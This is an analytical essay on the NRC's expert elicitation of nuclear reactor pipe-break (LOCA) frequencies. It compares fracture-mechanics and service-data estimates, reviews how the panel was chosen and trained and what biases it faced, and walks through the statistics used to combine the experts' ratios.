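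Counting simulated breaks doesn't work when they are very rare. PRAISE can concentrate its trials on the largest manufacturing flaws and correct for the uneven sampling, but it had no equivalent method for new fatigue cracks. In one version of the surge-line calculation, ten million trials took 36 hours and produced a single leak above 1,500 gallons per minute. A complete break would have required ten billion trials, or about four years of computing. Harris instead ran ten thousand trials, recorded the lengths of the cracks that leaked, and fitted an exponential curve to the longest ones. The cracks he plotted were up to about 12 inches long, but a complete break needed one of almost 32 inches. The resulting probability, 10⁻¹² over 25 years, therefore depends heavily on the curve still applying to cracks much longer than those simulated. Harris could check the curve against direct results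 for leaks above 100 gallons per minute, where its estimate was 17 times the direct result at 25 years and 3 times at 60.

Chapman used PRODIGAL, which Rolls-Royce developed for the British naval nuclear program. PRODIGAL simulates how the weld is made to predict its surface and buried flaws. It then calculates how these flaws grow by fatigue, and counts a failure when one gets through the wall or exceeds a fracture limit. Its output is the probability of a leak of any size. To convert this into LOCA categories, Chapman used his own judgment to estimate how far a crack opens once the metal has stretched permanently and how long cracks are when they fail.

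### Five cases and four analysts

The panel defined five piping base cases covering a range of pipe sizes and kinds of damage, including thermal fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated changes in temperature.

| Base case | Pipe size (inches) | Material | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWR hot leg | 30 | stainless steel, nickel-alloy weld | stress corrosion |
| PWR surge line | 10 | stainless steel, nickel-alloy weld | stress corrosion, thermal fatigue |
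| PWR injection nozzle | 4 | carbon or stainless steel | thermal fatigue |
| BWR recirculation | 12 and 28 | stainless steel, nickel-alloy weld | stress corrosion |
| BWR feedwater | 12 | carbon steel | flow-accelerated corrosion, thermal fatigue |

All five cases assumed normal operating loads and routine inspection. The recirculation case also assumed the older water chemistry, with a reinforcing layer of weld metal added after 20 years. These definitions were too vague to calculate from, so the four analysts also agreed on pipe layouts, weld counts and stresses.

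The NRC published these Category 1 frequencies, per calendar year, for the first 25 years of operation:

| Base case | Galyean (service data) | Lydell (service data) | Harris (PFM) | Chapman (PFM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWR hot leg | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| PWR surge line | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PWR injection nozzle | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹² |
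| BWR recirculation | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻³ | no estimate |
| BWR feedwater | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁷ | no estimate |

### Where the gaps came from

The injection nozzle has a thermal sleeve, a liner that protects the hot metal from the colder water coming in. Chapman assumed the sleeve was intact, while Harris assumed it had failed, because the sleeves had usually failed where plants found cracks. When Harris tried an intact sleeve and stresses similar to Chapman's, the gap between their results shrank from seven orders of magnitude to three. The NRC attributed the remaining gap to unexplained differences in the modeling.

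The average for the fleet depends on how often sleeves fail, so neither number gives it. If one nozzle in a hundred has a failed sleeve, the average is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and raising Chapman's figure for the other ninety-nine a thousandfold would hardly change it. The sleeve failure rate is therefore the most useful thing to know here, and neither fracture calculation provides it.

Chapman's hot-leg figure is so low because he left out stress corrosion, the only kind of damage specified for that case. He modeled only fatigue cracks growing from manufacturing flaws, and the hot leg goes through few large changes in stress. Harris calculated that the chance of a Category 1 break at the most stressed weld within 25 years was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ with fatigue alone, but 8 × 10⁻⁷ when the same kinds of flaws grew by stress corrosion.

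Harris's fatigue-only result works out to about 10⁻²⁰ per year, roughly a billion times lower than Chapman's, though both modeled fatigue from manufacturing flaws in the same pipe. One difference in their inputs was that Chapman included an earthquake, but adding one to Harris's run raised his result only about tenfold.

The NRC defended such tiny numbers by comparing them to the chance of winning three lotteries with one ticket in each. If each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of winning all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and that calculation is correct even though the event is incredible. But the rules of a lottery are known, whereas a model of pipe breaks may leave out a cause. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that it omits something that breaks pipes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per year, the expected frequency is at least 10⁻¹⁰ per year, however small the model's estimate. The hot-leg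 results are therefore good evidence that fatigue from manufacturing flaws is a negligible cause of breaks there, but very weak evidence about the frequency of hot-leg breaks from all causes.

In the feedwater case, PRAISE did not model flow-accelerated corrosion, the process that burst the pipe at Surry. The omission matters more for larger breaks. Harris's Category 3 figure was below 10⁻¹², while Galyean's and Lydell's were both above 10⁻⁷. Lydell's estimate of the leak rate from service data used 20 reported incidents in which no water had come through the wall, and the NRC considered it too high.

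Harris's estimate for the recirculation pipes was the highest, about 170 times Galyean's and 970 times Lydell's. He followed the case definition, which specified the older water chemistry, whereas the other two used cracking rates from after plants took measures against stress corrosion. Galyean found that cracking was about 60 times as frequent before 1985 as afterward. That could explain much of the gap between Harris's and Galyean's estimates, but probably not all of the gap between Harris's and Lydell's.

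### Why the service-data estimates agreed

Galyean's and Lydell's estimates were within a factor of nine of each other in every case, closer than the fracture results. Their agreement is only weak confirmation because Lydell's larger database included all the events in Galyean's. Both also reduced the frequency by about half an order of magnitude for each step up in break size, so estimates that started close together stayed close.

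Some of the agreement at Category 1 also comes from the arithmetic, because Galyean counted no breaks, Lydell counted no large leaks, and each added half an event to his count of zero. They divided the frequency among systems differently, so the agreement is modest evidence that their divisions are consistent. However, if leaks are a poor guide to breaks, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

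Fracture calculations can also agree by accident. For a Category 5 break of the hot leg, Harris estimated a frequency of 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ and Chapman 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, less than a factor of two apart, although only one of them had modeled stress corrosion. The estimates from service data were more than a million times higher.

### Sensitivity to toughness and stress

Toughness is a cracked metal's resistance to tearing. Some cast stainless steels lose toughness after years at high temperature, so Harris repeated the fatigue-only hot-leg calculation with embrittled metal. According to the NRC, the most embrittled steel raised the Category 1 frequency by five orders of magnitude, and smaller losses of toughness raised it by about one.

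Only part of that increase came from toughness. Harris's normal calculation included a hydrostatic test, in which the plant pressurizes the pipes before they enter service so that the worst flaws fail then. He had to leave the test out for embrittled metal because every weld that was going to fail did so during the test. When both calculations omit the test, embrittlement raises the Category 1 probability about a thousandfold and the probability of a complete break about twenty-thousandfold. However, the NRC didn't expect hot-leg welds to become that brittle.

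The NRC also cited an earlier comparison of a crack in tough pipe metal with one in less tough weld metal, in which the probability of failure for a given leak rate differed by up to five orders of magnitude. Either calculation can be realistic for a particular joint, depending on its material, how it was made and where the crack runs.

Stresses matter at least as much. Using one set of surge-line stresses, Harris calculated a 77 percent chance of a leak at the most stressed elbow within 40 years. When he used a more detailed stress analysis from an actual plant, in which the stress varied around the pipe, the chance fell to 8 × 10⁻⁷.

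### Calibration against observed leaks

One way to restrain such a model is to adjust uncertain inputs until it reproduces what plants have seen. Harris did this for the recirculation pipes. Past leak rates there were mostly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per weld-year, so he varied the normal operating stress and compared the results:

| Average stress (pounds per square inch) | Calculated leaks per weld-year |
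|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15,000 | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻² |

A stress of 12,000 fitted best. It also gave a reasonable match to the depths of cracks that inspectors had found before they leaked, which is a better test than the leak rate alone. (For the base case Harris used 20,000, but at only two welds. This gave nearly the same number of leaks for the whole system as 12,000 at all 49.)

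However, a model can get the leak rate right and still be badly wrong about the chance of a leak becoming a break. In Harris's recirculation runs, about half of the cracks that leaked went on to exceed 100 gallons per minute. Lydell's record for small-diameter BWR pipes had 42 through-wall cracks and no large leaks. The 1999 study NUREG/CR-5750 covered 710 reactor-years of US BWR operation, in which Harris's frequency would imply six or seven Category 1 breaks from this system alone, but none occurred. Both comparisons are rough, because Lydell's cracks were in smaller pipes and some of the reactor-years came after plants had improved their pipes and water. Still, they suggest that the calibrated model greatly overestimated the chance of a leak becoming a break.

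At the injection nozzle, calibrating the model to match experience lowered the calculated break frequency. With a failed sleeve and the original stresses, Harris calculated a 0.4 percent chance of a leak within 25 years, which was too low to match experience. When he added a stress of 25,000 pounds per square inch, repeated every hour, the chance rose to 73 percent. But the chance of a leak above 100 gallons per minute fell from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to less than 10⁻⁵, because the extra stress drove cracks through the wall before they could spread around the pipe, and the plant would find the resulting leaks. Harris's base-case figure for Category 1 fits the run with the original stresses and is far above the upper limit from the calibrated run.

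The hot leg and surge line had hardly any leaks to calibrate against, and small changes in the inputs moved the leak rate by several orders of magnitude. The NRC says that Harris could have matched Lydell's leak rates for these pipes more closely, but that the inputs were chosen to give Category 1 frequencies comparable with the service-data estimates. In the hot-leg run used for the base case, the most stressed weld had a 92 percent chance of leaking within 25 years, far more than plants had experienced. Any agreement between Harris's Category 1 figures for these two pipes and those of Galyean and Lydell is therefore not independent support for either method.

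A fracture mechanics model can match the observed number of small leaks exactly and still give the wrong frequency of large breaks. Leak data test how well the model predicts a crack growing through the pipe wall. A large break also depends on how far the crack has spread around the pipe, whether anyone notices the leak, what unusual loads occur and how tough the metal is. Many combinations of these factors give the same number of small leaks but very different numbers of large breaks.

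### How the panelists used the results

PFM is more reliable for estimating how much a particular measure helps, since some of the errors then affect both sides of the comparison. Chapman calculated that inspecting a surge-line weld after 10, 20 and 30 years would cut its probability of failing within 60 years by a factor of 20, and that two more inspections would raise this factor only to 28. Such effects are hard to estimate from service data. The result still depends on the model, because Chapman assumed that no new cracks would form in service, and if they did, the later inspections would help more.

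The NRC explained to the panelists why the four sets of results differed, but did not try to reconcile them during the study. It wanted the range of results to inform the panelists' own uncertainty. The panelists gave their first answers using interim figures, some of which later changed by a factor of ten or more, and they could revise those answers once the final figures were ready. The NRC later re-examined the recirculation, hot-leg and surge-line cases with updated tools.

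Some panelists relied extensively on the base cases, some used only their relative trends, and others ignored them. Those who anchored on the base cases generally chose the versions based on service data, most often for Category 1. A few used the fracture mechanics results to extend their estimates to larger breaks or beyond 25 years.

The NRC justified this by arguing that modeling assumptions affect the absolute frequency more than the trend with break size. The surge line is a clear exception. Between Category 1 and Category 4, the frequency falls by a factor of 33 in Galyean's results, 81 in Lydell's, 100 in Chapman's and more than seven million in Harris's. If two panelists had started from the same Category 1 estimate, the one who applied Harris's trend would have obtained a Category 4 frequency about 76,000 times lower than the one who applied Chapman's.

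## Choosing, training and questioning the experts

The base cases covered only a few pipes and components. The NRC relied on the panelists' judgment for everything else, including the effects of another 35 years of aging. It had already tested the questions on its own staff.

### The pilot

In spring 2002, a group of NRC staff answered a questionnaire about LOCA frequencies. Using the frequencies in the 1999 study NUREG/CR-5750 as a baseline, they estimated how much each piping system or component differed from it. The agency used the results as interim figures for another possible rule change, which would drop the requirement that plants be able to handle a simultaneous LOCA and loss of outside power.

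The pilot exposed several faults. The staff filled in the questionnaire with nobody there to explain it, and the NRC concluded that this had harmed both their understanding and their answers. For the main study, it interviewed every panelist. The baseline frequencies combined many conditions, which made it hard for participants to tell what they were adjusting from, so the panel later specified its base cases in detail. Many participants found a single 35-year forecast too difficult, so the main study split the period at 40 years. General questions, on subjects such as hydrogen explosions and leak detection, didn't specify a pipe, even though the answers depend on which pipe is involved. The pilot had also covered stuck valves and broken pipes together, and the NRC decided to treat the valves separately because they fail in different ways.

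According to the minutes in the NRC study, the new panel would not see the pilot's results until after its last meeting, so that its estimates would remain independent.

### Choosing the panel

The NRC asked knowledgeable people in the industry and the agency to suggest experts and drew up a list of 55. It invited 25 of them, asked for résumés and self-assessments of their expertise, and chose 12 to get a variety of specialties and employers. All 12 had at least 25 years of relevant experience in commercial nuclear power.

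The NRC counted two panelists from the European regulatory community, three who represented reactor vendors and owners' groups, four who were mainly NRC consultants, and three who had done extensive research for owners' groups and individual plants. Everyone on the panel therefore had ties to the industry or to a regulator, and some had ties to both. According to the biographies in the NRC appendices, Sam Ranganath had spent over 28 years working on BWRs at General Electric. Fred Simonen, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had written the piping chapters of a draft NRC regulatory guide. Karen Gott, of the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, spent six months of 2003 working at the NRC. Galyean had co-written the 1999 estimates that the panel set out to replace.

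The NRC wanted balance more than independence. Lee Abramson, its specialist in elicitation methods, told the panel that both utilities and regulators had to be represented. The NRC may have had no alternative, since few people learn much about cracks in reactor pipes without working for one or the other. But balance only helps if the two sides are biased in different directions. In 2003 the industry was petitioning for a looser rule and the NRC was working on one, so low estimates would have suited both. The mix of employers is therefore weak protection against a shared bias, though this isn't evidence that anyone slanted an answer.

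The panelists also shared much of their professional background. Many had worked on the same engineering society's codes and committees, and Guy DeBoo and Gery Wilkowski belonged to the same working groups on evaluating flaws. A panel of twelve provides less information when its members have read the same papers and written the same rules.

Seven of the nine people on the team that ran the elicitation were NRC staff, so the panelists who consulted for the NRC gave their estimates in front of a client. The NRC promised to keep individual answers confidential, and the minutes identify panelists' results only by letter. Confidentiality protected panelists from pressure by their employers, but it prevents readers from checking whether those with industry ties gave lower estimates.

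The NRC planned to give every panelist's answers equal weight. Abramson said that with a panel of this size, weighting by expertise shouldn't make a substantial difference. But panelists could skip questions outside their field, and by February 2004 only six had answered those about BWR vessels, pumps and valves.

### The training exercise

The training took place at the panel's first meeting, in February 2003. Abramson described common biases, including the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The panelists and some of the organizers then answered four almanac-type questions, which had known answers but were outside their field. One question was how many American men were aged 65 or over. The other three were about arthritis, cataracts, diabetes, hearing loss, heart disease and prostate disease in men of different ages.

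For each answer they gave a mid value, a lower bound and an upper bound, with a 5 percent chance that the truth lay below the lower bound and a 5 percent chance that it lay above the upper one. If people judge their own uncertainty correctly, 90 percent of their ranges should contain the true answer. The NRC reported these results:

| Question | Type | Ranges given | Ranges containing the true answer |
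|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 65 or over in 2000 | number | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Rate of each condition at 65 or over | rate | 90 | 55 (61%) |
| Rate at 45–64 ÷ rate at 65 or over | ratio | 96 | 69 (72%) |
| Rate under 45 ÷ rate at 45–64 | ratio | 96 | 68 (71%) |

The ranges were too narrow on every question, and the NRC later tested a correction for this overconfidence in the panel's LOCA estimates. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, noted that people may be well calibrated in their own field even if they do badly on almanac questions. The exercise had no questions about pipes, so it can't show whether the engineers were equally overconfident about them.

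The NRC also concluded that the group had no systematic bias. The mid values were mostly too low on the third question and too high on the fourth, with no overall bias on the second. But errors in opposite directions on two health questions don't show that errors about pipes will cancel. The LOCA answers all feed into the same few totals, so a bias shared by the experts would also bias those totals.

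### Why the NRC asked for ratios

The NRC asked panelists how many times more or less frequent a break would be in one component than in a base case, rather than asking for the frequency itself. The NRC argued that engineers can compare materials, loads and kinds of damage from experience, but almost nobody has experience of how often a particular combination of them breaks a pipe. Brothers agreed that ratios avoid the difficulty people have with very small probabilities.

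The NRC also cited the training exercise, in which the ranges for ratios contained the truth more often than the ranges for rates (about 71 percent of the time, against 61 percent). This is only slight support for using ratios. The ranges that contained the truth most often were for a plain number, the count of older men. Arthritis also accounts for about half of the gap between ratios and rates, because 10 of the 15 ranges for its rate missed. Without arthritis in any of the three health questions, the figures are 67 percent for rates and 72 percent for ratios.

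A range can also contain the truth just because it is wide, so the mid values matter too. The median answer was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on each of the three health questions, whether it was a rate or a ratio. In this exercise, asking for ratios made people's ranges somewhat more reliable but didn't bring their best guesses any closer to the truth. The true ratios were also all between 0.05 and 0.56, while the ratios between reactor components can be in the hundreds or thousands. The argument from engineering experience is therefore a better reason for using ratios than this exercise is.

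### A worked example

The NRC gave an example of how a panelist might rate a PWR's residual heat removal pipes, which carry the water that cools the core after shutdown. The panelist chooses the base case for stress corrosion in the hot leg, because stress corrosion seems the most likely cause of a LOCA in these pipes too. They then compare the two systems' records of cracks and leaks, loads and numbers of welds, and choose ratios of 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 0 for the six LOCA categories.

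To turn the ratios into frequencies, the analyst multiplies them by the base-case values. With Galyean's hot-leg figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Category 1 and his half-order steps, the results per reactor-year are:

| LOCA category | Ratio to hot leg | Frequency for the residual heat removal pipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
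| 5 | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The ratios fall because, in the panelist's view, most past cracks and leaks came from mechanical fatigue, which tends to cause small LOCAs rather than complete breaks. As a result, the frequency falls by a factor of 2,000 between Categories 1 and 5, compared with 100 for the hot leg. The last ratio is zero because the pipes are at most 12 inches across, too small for a Category 6 break even if completely severed.

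Applying the same ratios to Chapman's hot-leg figure would give a Category 1 frequency of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, about 8,000 times lower. The choice of base case can therefore matter far more than the ratio. The example is also slightly inconsistent, because the panelist chooses the base case because of stress corrosion but bases the ratios partly on mechanical fatigue.

### Top-down and bottom-up questions

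The residual heat removal example is "top-down" because the panelist judges a whole piping system at once. In the "bottom-up" version, the panelist judges particular combinations of material, shape, load, damage and maintenance within a system, and the analysts add up the judgments.

The NRC's bottom-up example concerns stress corrosion in BWR pipes. In the base case, a layer of weld metal reinforces the cracked joint, while the panelist is considering pipes protected only by adding hydrogen to the water. The panelist believes both measures slow crack growth equally, but the extra metal also doubles the stress needed to break the joint. If a load big enough to break the plain joint is ten times as likely as one big enough to break the reinforced joint, the ratio of the panelist's case to the base case is 10 for every size of break.

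Bottom-up answers set out the physical reasoning more fully, so a colleague can dispute one step of it, but they require more judgments. Top-down answers are quicker to give and closer to the way Galyean had divided up the service record. At the June 2003 meeting, Chapman objected that the top-down approach started with the final answer they were looking for. Abramson replied that the panel's numbers would let the team break the problem into small pieces. The NRC encouraged panelists to try both sets of questions as a check. A few did, and adjusted their answers until the two sets agreed.

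For piping systems without a base case, panelists could use a "reference case", a specified set of conditions with no assigned frequency, as an intermediate step. They might compare the cold leg's reference case with the hot-leg base case, then compare other cold-leg conditions with that reference case. The analysts multiply the two ratios, so if each is too high by a factor of three, the result is too high by a factor of nine.

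Questions about vessels, valves and pumps used failure scenarios, such as a worker incorrectly tightening the reactor head bolts and nobody noticing during later tests. The NRC considered elicitation most valuable for failures like this, which the usual models can't represent.

### How the panelists worked

No two panelists used exactly the same approach, according to the NRC. Some modified the base cases or created their own. A few gave absolute frequencies anyway, and the NRC's team converted them into ratios. The NRC allowed this because it wanted each panelist to use the method they trusted most.

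The panelists' answers did not all cover the same things. At the final meeting in February 2004, the group learned that Panelist J's estimates for PWR vessels and other non-piping components included only fatigue. According to the minutes in the NRC study, adding other kinds of damage would raise these estimates by two or three orders of magnitude, but they would still be low and would probably not change the group's median. Panelist F had left the reactor vessel out of the Category 1 estimate for BWRs, and the group couldn't tell whether the panelist considered it unimportant or had no way to evaluate it. Some of the spread between experts therefore comes from differences in what they counted rather than disagreement about how often pipes break.

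### The interviews

Panelists had one to four months to prepare their answers, and most sent them in before the interview. The NRC's team then interviewed each panelist for a full day. All attended in person at NRC headquarters except Helmut Schulz of the German organization GRS, who took part by video.

The NRC interviewed panelists separately so that one or two forceful people couldn't dominate. Robert Tregoning, who ran the project for the agency, gave this reason to an advisory committee in November 2003. He said that the agency had "actively solicited 12 different opinions" and did not let panelists consult each other about their answers (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies & Practices Subcommittee*, 2003). Before the interviews, however, the panelists had defined the issues together and discussed the same base cases.

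The interviewers asked panelists for reasons as well as numbers, and compared the two. They quite often found contradictions, such as numbers that did not match what the panelist said about the causes of breaks. Some arose because the panelist had misunderstood the question. The pilot had used a questionnaire, which left no chance to correct such misunderstandings. The team recorded each session and listed the points to resolve, and the panelist then had one to four months to revise the answers.

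Panelists left out many of the uncertainty bounds. A full top-down answer for one piping system required a mid value and two bounds for six LOCA categories at three plant ages, or 54 numbers, and the panel had listed 14 piping systems for PWRs alone. The NRC's team filled in missing bounds to match the ranges the same person had given elsewhere. It did not fill in answers where panelists had said they lacked expertise, and it let each panelist check and change the additions. This was a reasonable way to complete the set, but NRC staff first wrote down some of the uncertainty attributed to the experts, and the mean depends on the bounds.

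Panelists' complaints at the final meeting suggest that many of the gaps came from a lack of time. They found the amount of background material overwhelming. Tregoning had been called away to work on the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which delayed the project and left panelists only a few weeks at the end to respond. Bruce Bishop, of Westinghouse, wanted time to work on the answers during the meetings, because other work took priority once he got home.

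### Revising the answers

At the February 2004 meeting, the NRC showed the panel everyone's results and the reasons behind unusual ones. Panelists could then change their answers. Tregoning discouraged them from doing so just to move closer to the others, but encouraged changes if a technical argument had made them reconsider. Only a few revised their estimates.

At the meeting, some panelists were also concerned that not everyone had allowed for a failing steam generator tube or control rod nozzle damaging others, so the NRC added questions about this.

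Brothers approved of the chance to revise, but thought that more discussion might have produced greater consistency and insights that no one would have reached alone. He also acknowledged that discussion risks groupthink and that research on whether groups should discuss their estimates is often contradictory. The rule against conforming preserved differences between panelists, whatever their source. Discussion could have removed those caused by omissions, such as Panelist J's, without pushing anyone to agree about the rest.

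### Safety culture

The panel considered safety culture separately from the condition of the pipes. It used the term broadly, to include management attitudes, economic pressure, regulation, human error and the loss of experienced workers. Panelists estimated how far changes in safety culture would raise or lower LOCA frequencies, relative to the present, in the next 15 years and in the 20 years after that. They did this separately for the industry and its regulator, and also estimated how closely the two were linked.

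Safety culture was treated separately because the panelists expected it to affect all components in much the same way and to have little connection with aging. That assumption is doubtful. One of the NRC's own examples of poor safety culture was inspectors misreading obvious signs of damage. Such mistakes do more harm where cracks are growing fast, so the effect of safety culture should depend on the pipe and its age.

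None of the panelists was an expert on organizations, and they disagreed about the evidence. According to the minutes of the final meeting, Bishop criticized a US safety culture in which a cracking problem wasn't recognized until cracks started to run around the circumference. Pete Riccardella, an engineering consultant, thought the issue was economic, since US utilities sold their power much more cheaply than those overseas. Schulz said reported events had not increased at plants in the last few years before they closed.

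The conclusion presented at that meeting was that safety culture had no effect on LOCA frequencies. The NRC made no adjustment for it, and the panel hardly discussed the decision. The estimates still reflect past safety culture through the service record, but they don't account for the possibility that it will change. If panelists thought safety culture was as likely to worsen as to improve, leaving the median alone would be right, but the range should still have been wider. Unlike a bad weld, an industry-wide decline in safety culture would also affect many plants at once.

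### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. The NRC's training listed it among the biases to avoid, and the NRC then gave the panelists base-case frequencies to "anchor" their answers. People are bad at estimating tiny frequencies from nothing, so a starting point helps, but it can also lead them to adjust too little. For example, if a component is really 1,000 times as likely to break as the base case, and a panelist adjusts only half the distance in orders of magnitude, the panelist will estimate that it is about 32 times as likely, which is about 32 times too low.

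There is a hint of this in the training exercise. The median answers were too low for all five true ratios of 0.3 or more, and too high for five of the six below 0.2. People bunched their guesses toward the middle, which made the conditions look more alike than they were. This is weak evidence about how engineers judge pipes, but the bias is in the direction that would cause concern.

The panel's own results contain a clearer sign of anchoring. Panelist C's estimated frequencies for BWR vessels, pumps and valves fell as the plants aged. According to the NRC minutes, C may have anchored on the BWR recirculation pipes, whose base-case frequency fell over time. C gave no reason for expecting the same of the other components.

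If a base-case frequency is ten times too high, every frequency calculated from it will be ten times too high, even if the ratio is exactly right. The errors don't cancel when several panelists start from the same figure. Most panelists who used the base cases chose the ones Galyean and Lydell derived from service data, so some of their agreement comes from relying on those two analysts' estimates. A range around a ratio doesn't automatically include the uncertainty in the base case, and the base-case analysts only had to provide best estimates. The NRC did ask panelists to judge the accuracy of each set of results before using it.

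Organizers can warn experts about anchoring and still not know whether the warning worked. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes an elicitation about groundwater at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. The organizers trained the experts on anchoring just before questioning them, but could not tell afterward whether anchoring had influenced the results. The NRC could have tested for anchoring by giving half the panel one set of base cases and half another. But the panel had only twelve people, and their answers already varied by orders of magnitude, so the test would have detected only a very strong effect.

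## Turning one expert's answers into a frequency estimate

The NRC's team entered each panelist's ratios and bounds into a standard spreadsheet. For each LOCA category and plant age, the team calculated the 5th percentile, median, mean and 95th percentile of the total break frequency. The calculation needs assumptions that the panelists didn't supply. The most important concern whether errors in the estimates for different components are correlated, and how high a frequency might be if it lies above the panelist's upper bound.

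### From three numbers to one component's frequency

Suppose an expert says that a component is 100 times as likely to break as the base case, with bounds of 10 and 500. The team fitted a split lognormal distribution to these numbers, which gives:

- upper error factor = upper bound ÷ mid value = 5
- lower error factor = mid value ÷ lower bound = 10
- σ for either half = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

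In the product of the ratio and the base-case frequency, the medians simply multiply, but the error factors don't, because the base case and the ratio are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction at once. The team treated the two errors as independent, on the grounds that different people had usually supplied the two numbers. The rule, applied to the upper and lower halves separately, is:

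- ln(combined error factor) = √[(ln base-case error factor)² + (ln ratio error factor)²]

The calculation therefore included the base case's uncertainty. The NRC generally gave each base-case frequency an error factor of 3, based on the uncertainty in operating experience, but panelists could change it. Panelists who had created their own anchors or given absolute frequencies expressed all of their uncertainty in their own bounds.

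An error factor of 3 for the base case looks too small, because even Galyean's and Lydell's Category 1 estimates differ by more than that in four of the five piping cases. If the ratio has an error factor of 10, raising the base-case error factor from 3 to 10 increases the combined error factor from 13 to 26 and roughly doubles the mean.

### A worked total

Here is a hypothetical expert's estimate of Category 1 breaks in two PWR piping systems. The ratio of 100 for the residual heat removal pipes relative to the hot leg comes from the earlier example. The bounds and the answers for the injection lines are invented. The base cases are Galyean's. Frequencies are in breaks per million reactor-years.

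| | Residual heat removal pipes | Injection lines |
|---|---|---|
| Base-case frequency | 0.15 (hot leg) | 2.3 (injection nozzle) |
| Ratio: lower, mid, upper | 10, 100, 500 | 0.4, 4, 40 |
| Median frequency | 15 | 9.2 |
| Lower error factor | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Upper error factor | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| 5th percentile | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 95th percentile | 105 | 118 |
| Mean | 29 | 30 |

The upper error factor for the residual heat removal pipes is exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 5)²)) = exp(√3.80) = exp(1.95) = 7.0, and multiplying the median by this factor gives the 95th percentile. The two means are almost equal, even though the injection-line median is much lower, because the expert is less sure how high the injection-line frequency could be.

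The team then added up the components. It assumed "perfect rank correlation", which means that if one component's frequency is at its 95th percentile, all the others are at theirs too. Each percentile of the total is then the sum of the same percentiles of the components:

- *p*th percentile of the total = sum of the components' *p*th percentiles

The 95th percentile of this total is 105 + 118, or 223. If the components' errors are independent, no such shortcut exists, and one has to simulate the sum or integrate it numerically. The results are:

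| Assumption | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rank correlation | 1.9 | 24 | 59 | 223 |
| Independence | 5.3 | 33 | 59 | about 190 |

The chance that both frequencies are below their medians is 50 percent under perfect rank correlation but only 25 percent under independence. Independence therefore makes a very low total less common, and the median of the total rises by more than a third. Both frequencies are also less likely to be very high together, which lowers the 95th percentile. The mean stays the same, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the frequencies are correlated.

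Panelists only had to assess the components that they thought together contributed at least 80 percent of the break frequency, so for most of them the team then scaled the total up to cover the rest. If an expert thought the assessed pipes contributed 85 percent, the team multiplied the total by 1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.18. These factors were between 1 and 2 and had narrow ranges, so they added little uncertainty.

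### How much the correlation assumption matters

The NRC chose perfect rank correlation because most panelists said that the main kinds of damage affect many systems in similar ways. If stress corrosion is worse than expected in one set of nickel-alloy welds, it's probably worse than expected in the others too. The shared base cases are another reason, since an error in a base case affects the estimate for every component compared with it.

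The agency also argued that panelists who were very unsure about one system tended to be very unsure about others, and took this as evidence of correlation. That doesn't follow, because someone can be equally unsure about the heights of two strangers without believing that if one is tall, the other is too.

To compare independence with perfect rank correlation, the team simulated ten sets of answers, chosen to include the most lopsided and uncertain ones, with 10,000 samples each. The 95th percentiles generally differed by less than a factor of two. So did most medians, but three differed by more. One of those, from a set with eight components and upper error factors of about 300, differed by more than a factor of ten. The 5th percentiles differed by a factor of up to nearly 100. In every set, the median and 5th percentile were lower under perfect rank correlation.

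The shortcut for multiplying split lognormals is only approximate, but its 5th and 95th percentiles were within 10 percent of those from the same simulations. Its medians were also within 10 percent, except for two that were about 20 and 30 percent too high.

Perfect rank correlation is usually the cautious choice for the 95th percentile, but not always. With eight independent components, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one frequency is above its own 95th percentile. If the error factors are very large, that one component can push the total above the sum of all eight 95th percentiles. Perfect rank correlation was not the cautious choice in two of the ten sets, both of which had very large upper error factors.

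The NRC kept perfect rank correlation for every panelist, pointing out that means and 95th percentiles matter most in applications. That is a reasonable defense for risk models that use the mean, but the assumption lowers the medians, especially where experts were least sure.

### Atwood's correction

The panelists weren't qualified to check this part of the work, so the NRC asked two outsiders, Brothers and the statistician Corwin Atwood, to review it. Atwood had co-authored the 1999 study NUREG/CR-5750. Tregoning said the review took place in August and September 2004, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee* (2004).

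Atwood found errors in the baseline calculation. The team had approximated the means of summed distributions, and he gave it an exact formula. The NRC corrected the errors, removed approximations from the sums where it could, tested the remaining ones by simulation at his request, and recalculated every panelist's results. In its account of the review, the NRC didn't describe the errors further or say how much the results changed.

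In the corrected procedure, the team calculates the mean separately from the percentiles. For each component, it multiplies the base case's mean by the ratio's mean to get the component's mean, then adds up the components' means. For the residual heat removal pipes, the base case's mean is 1.25 times its median and the ratio's mean is 1.56 times its mid value, so the component's mean is 15 × 1.25 × 1.56, or 29. Multiplying the means is exact if the base case and the ratio are independent, and adding the components' means is exact even if the components are correlated.

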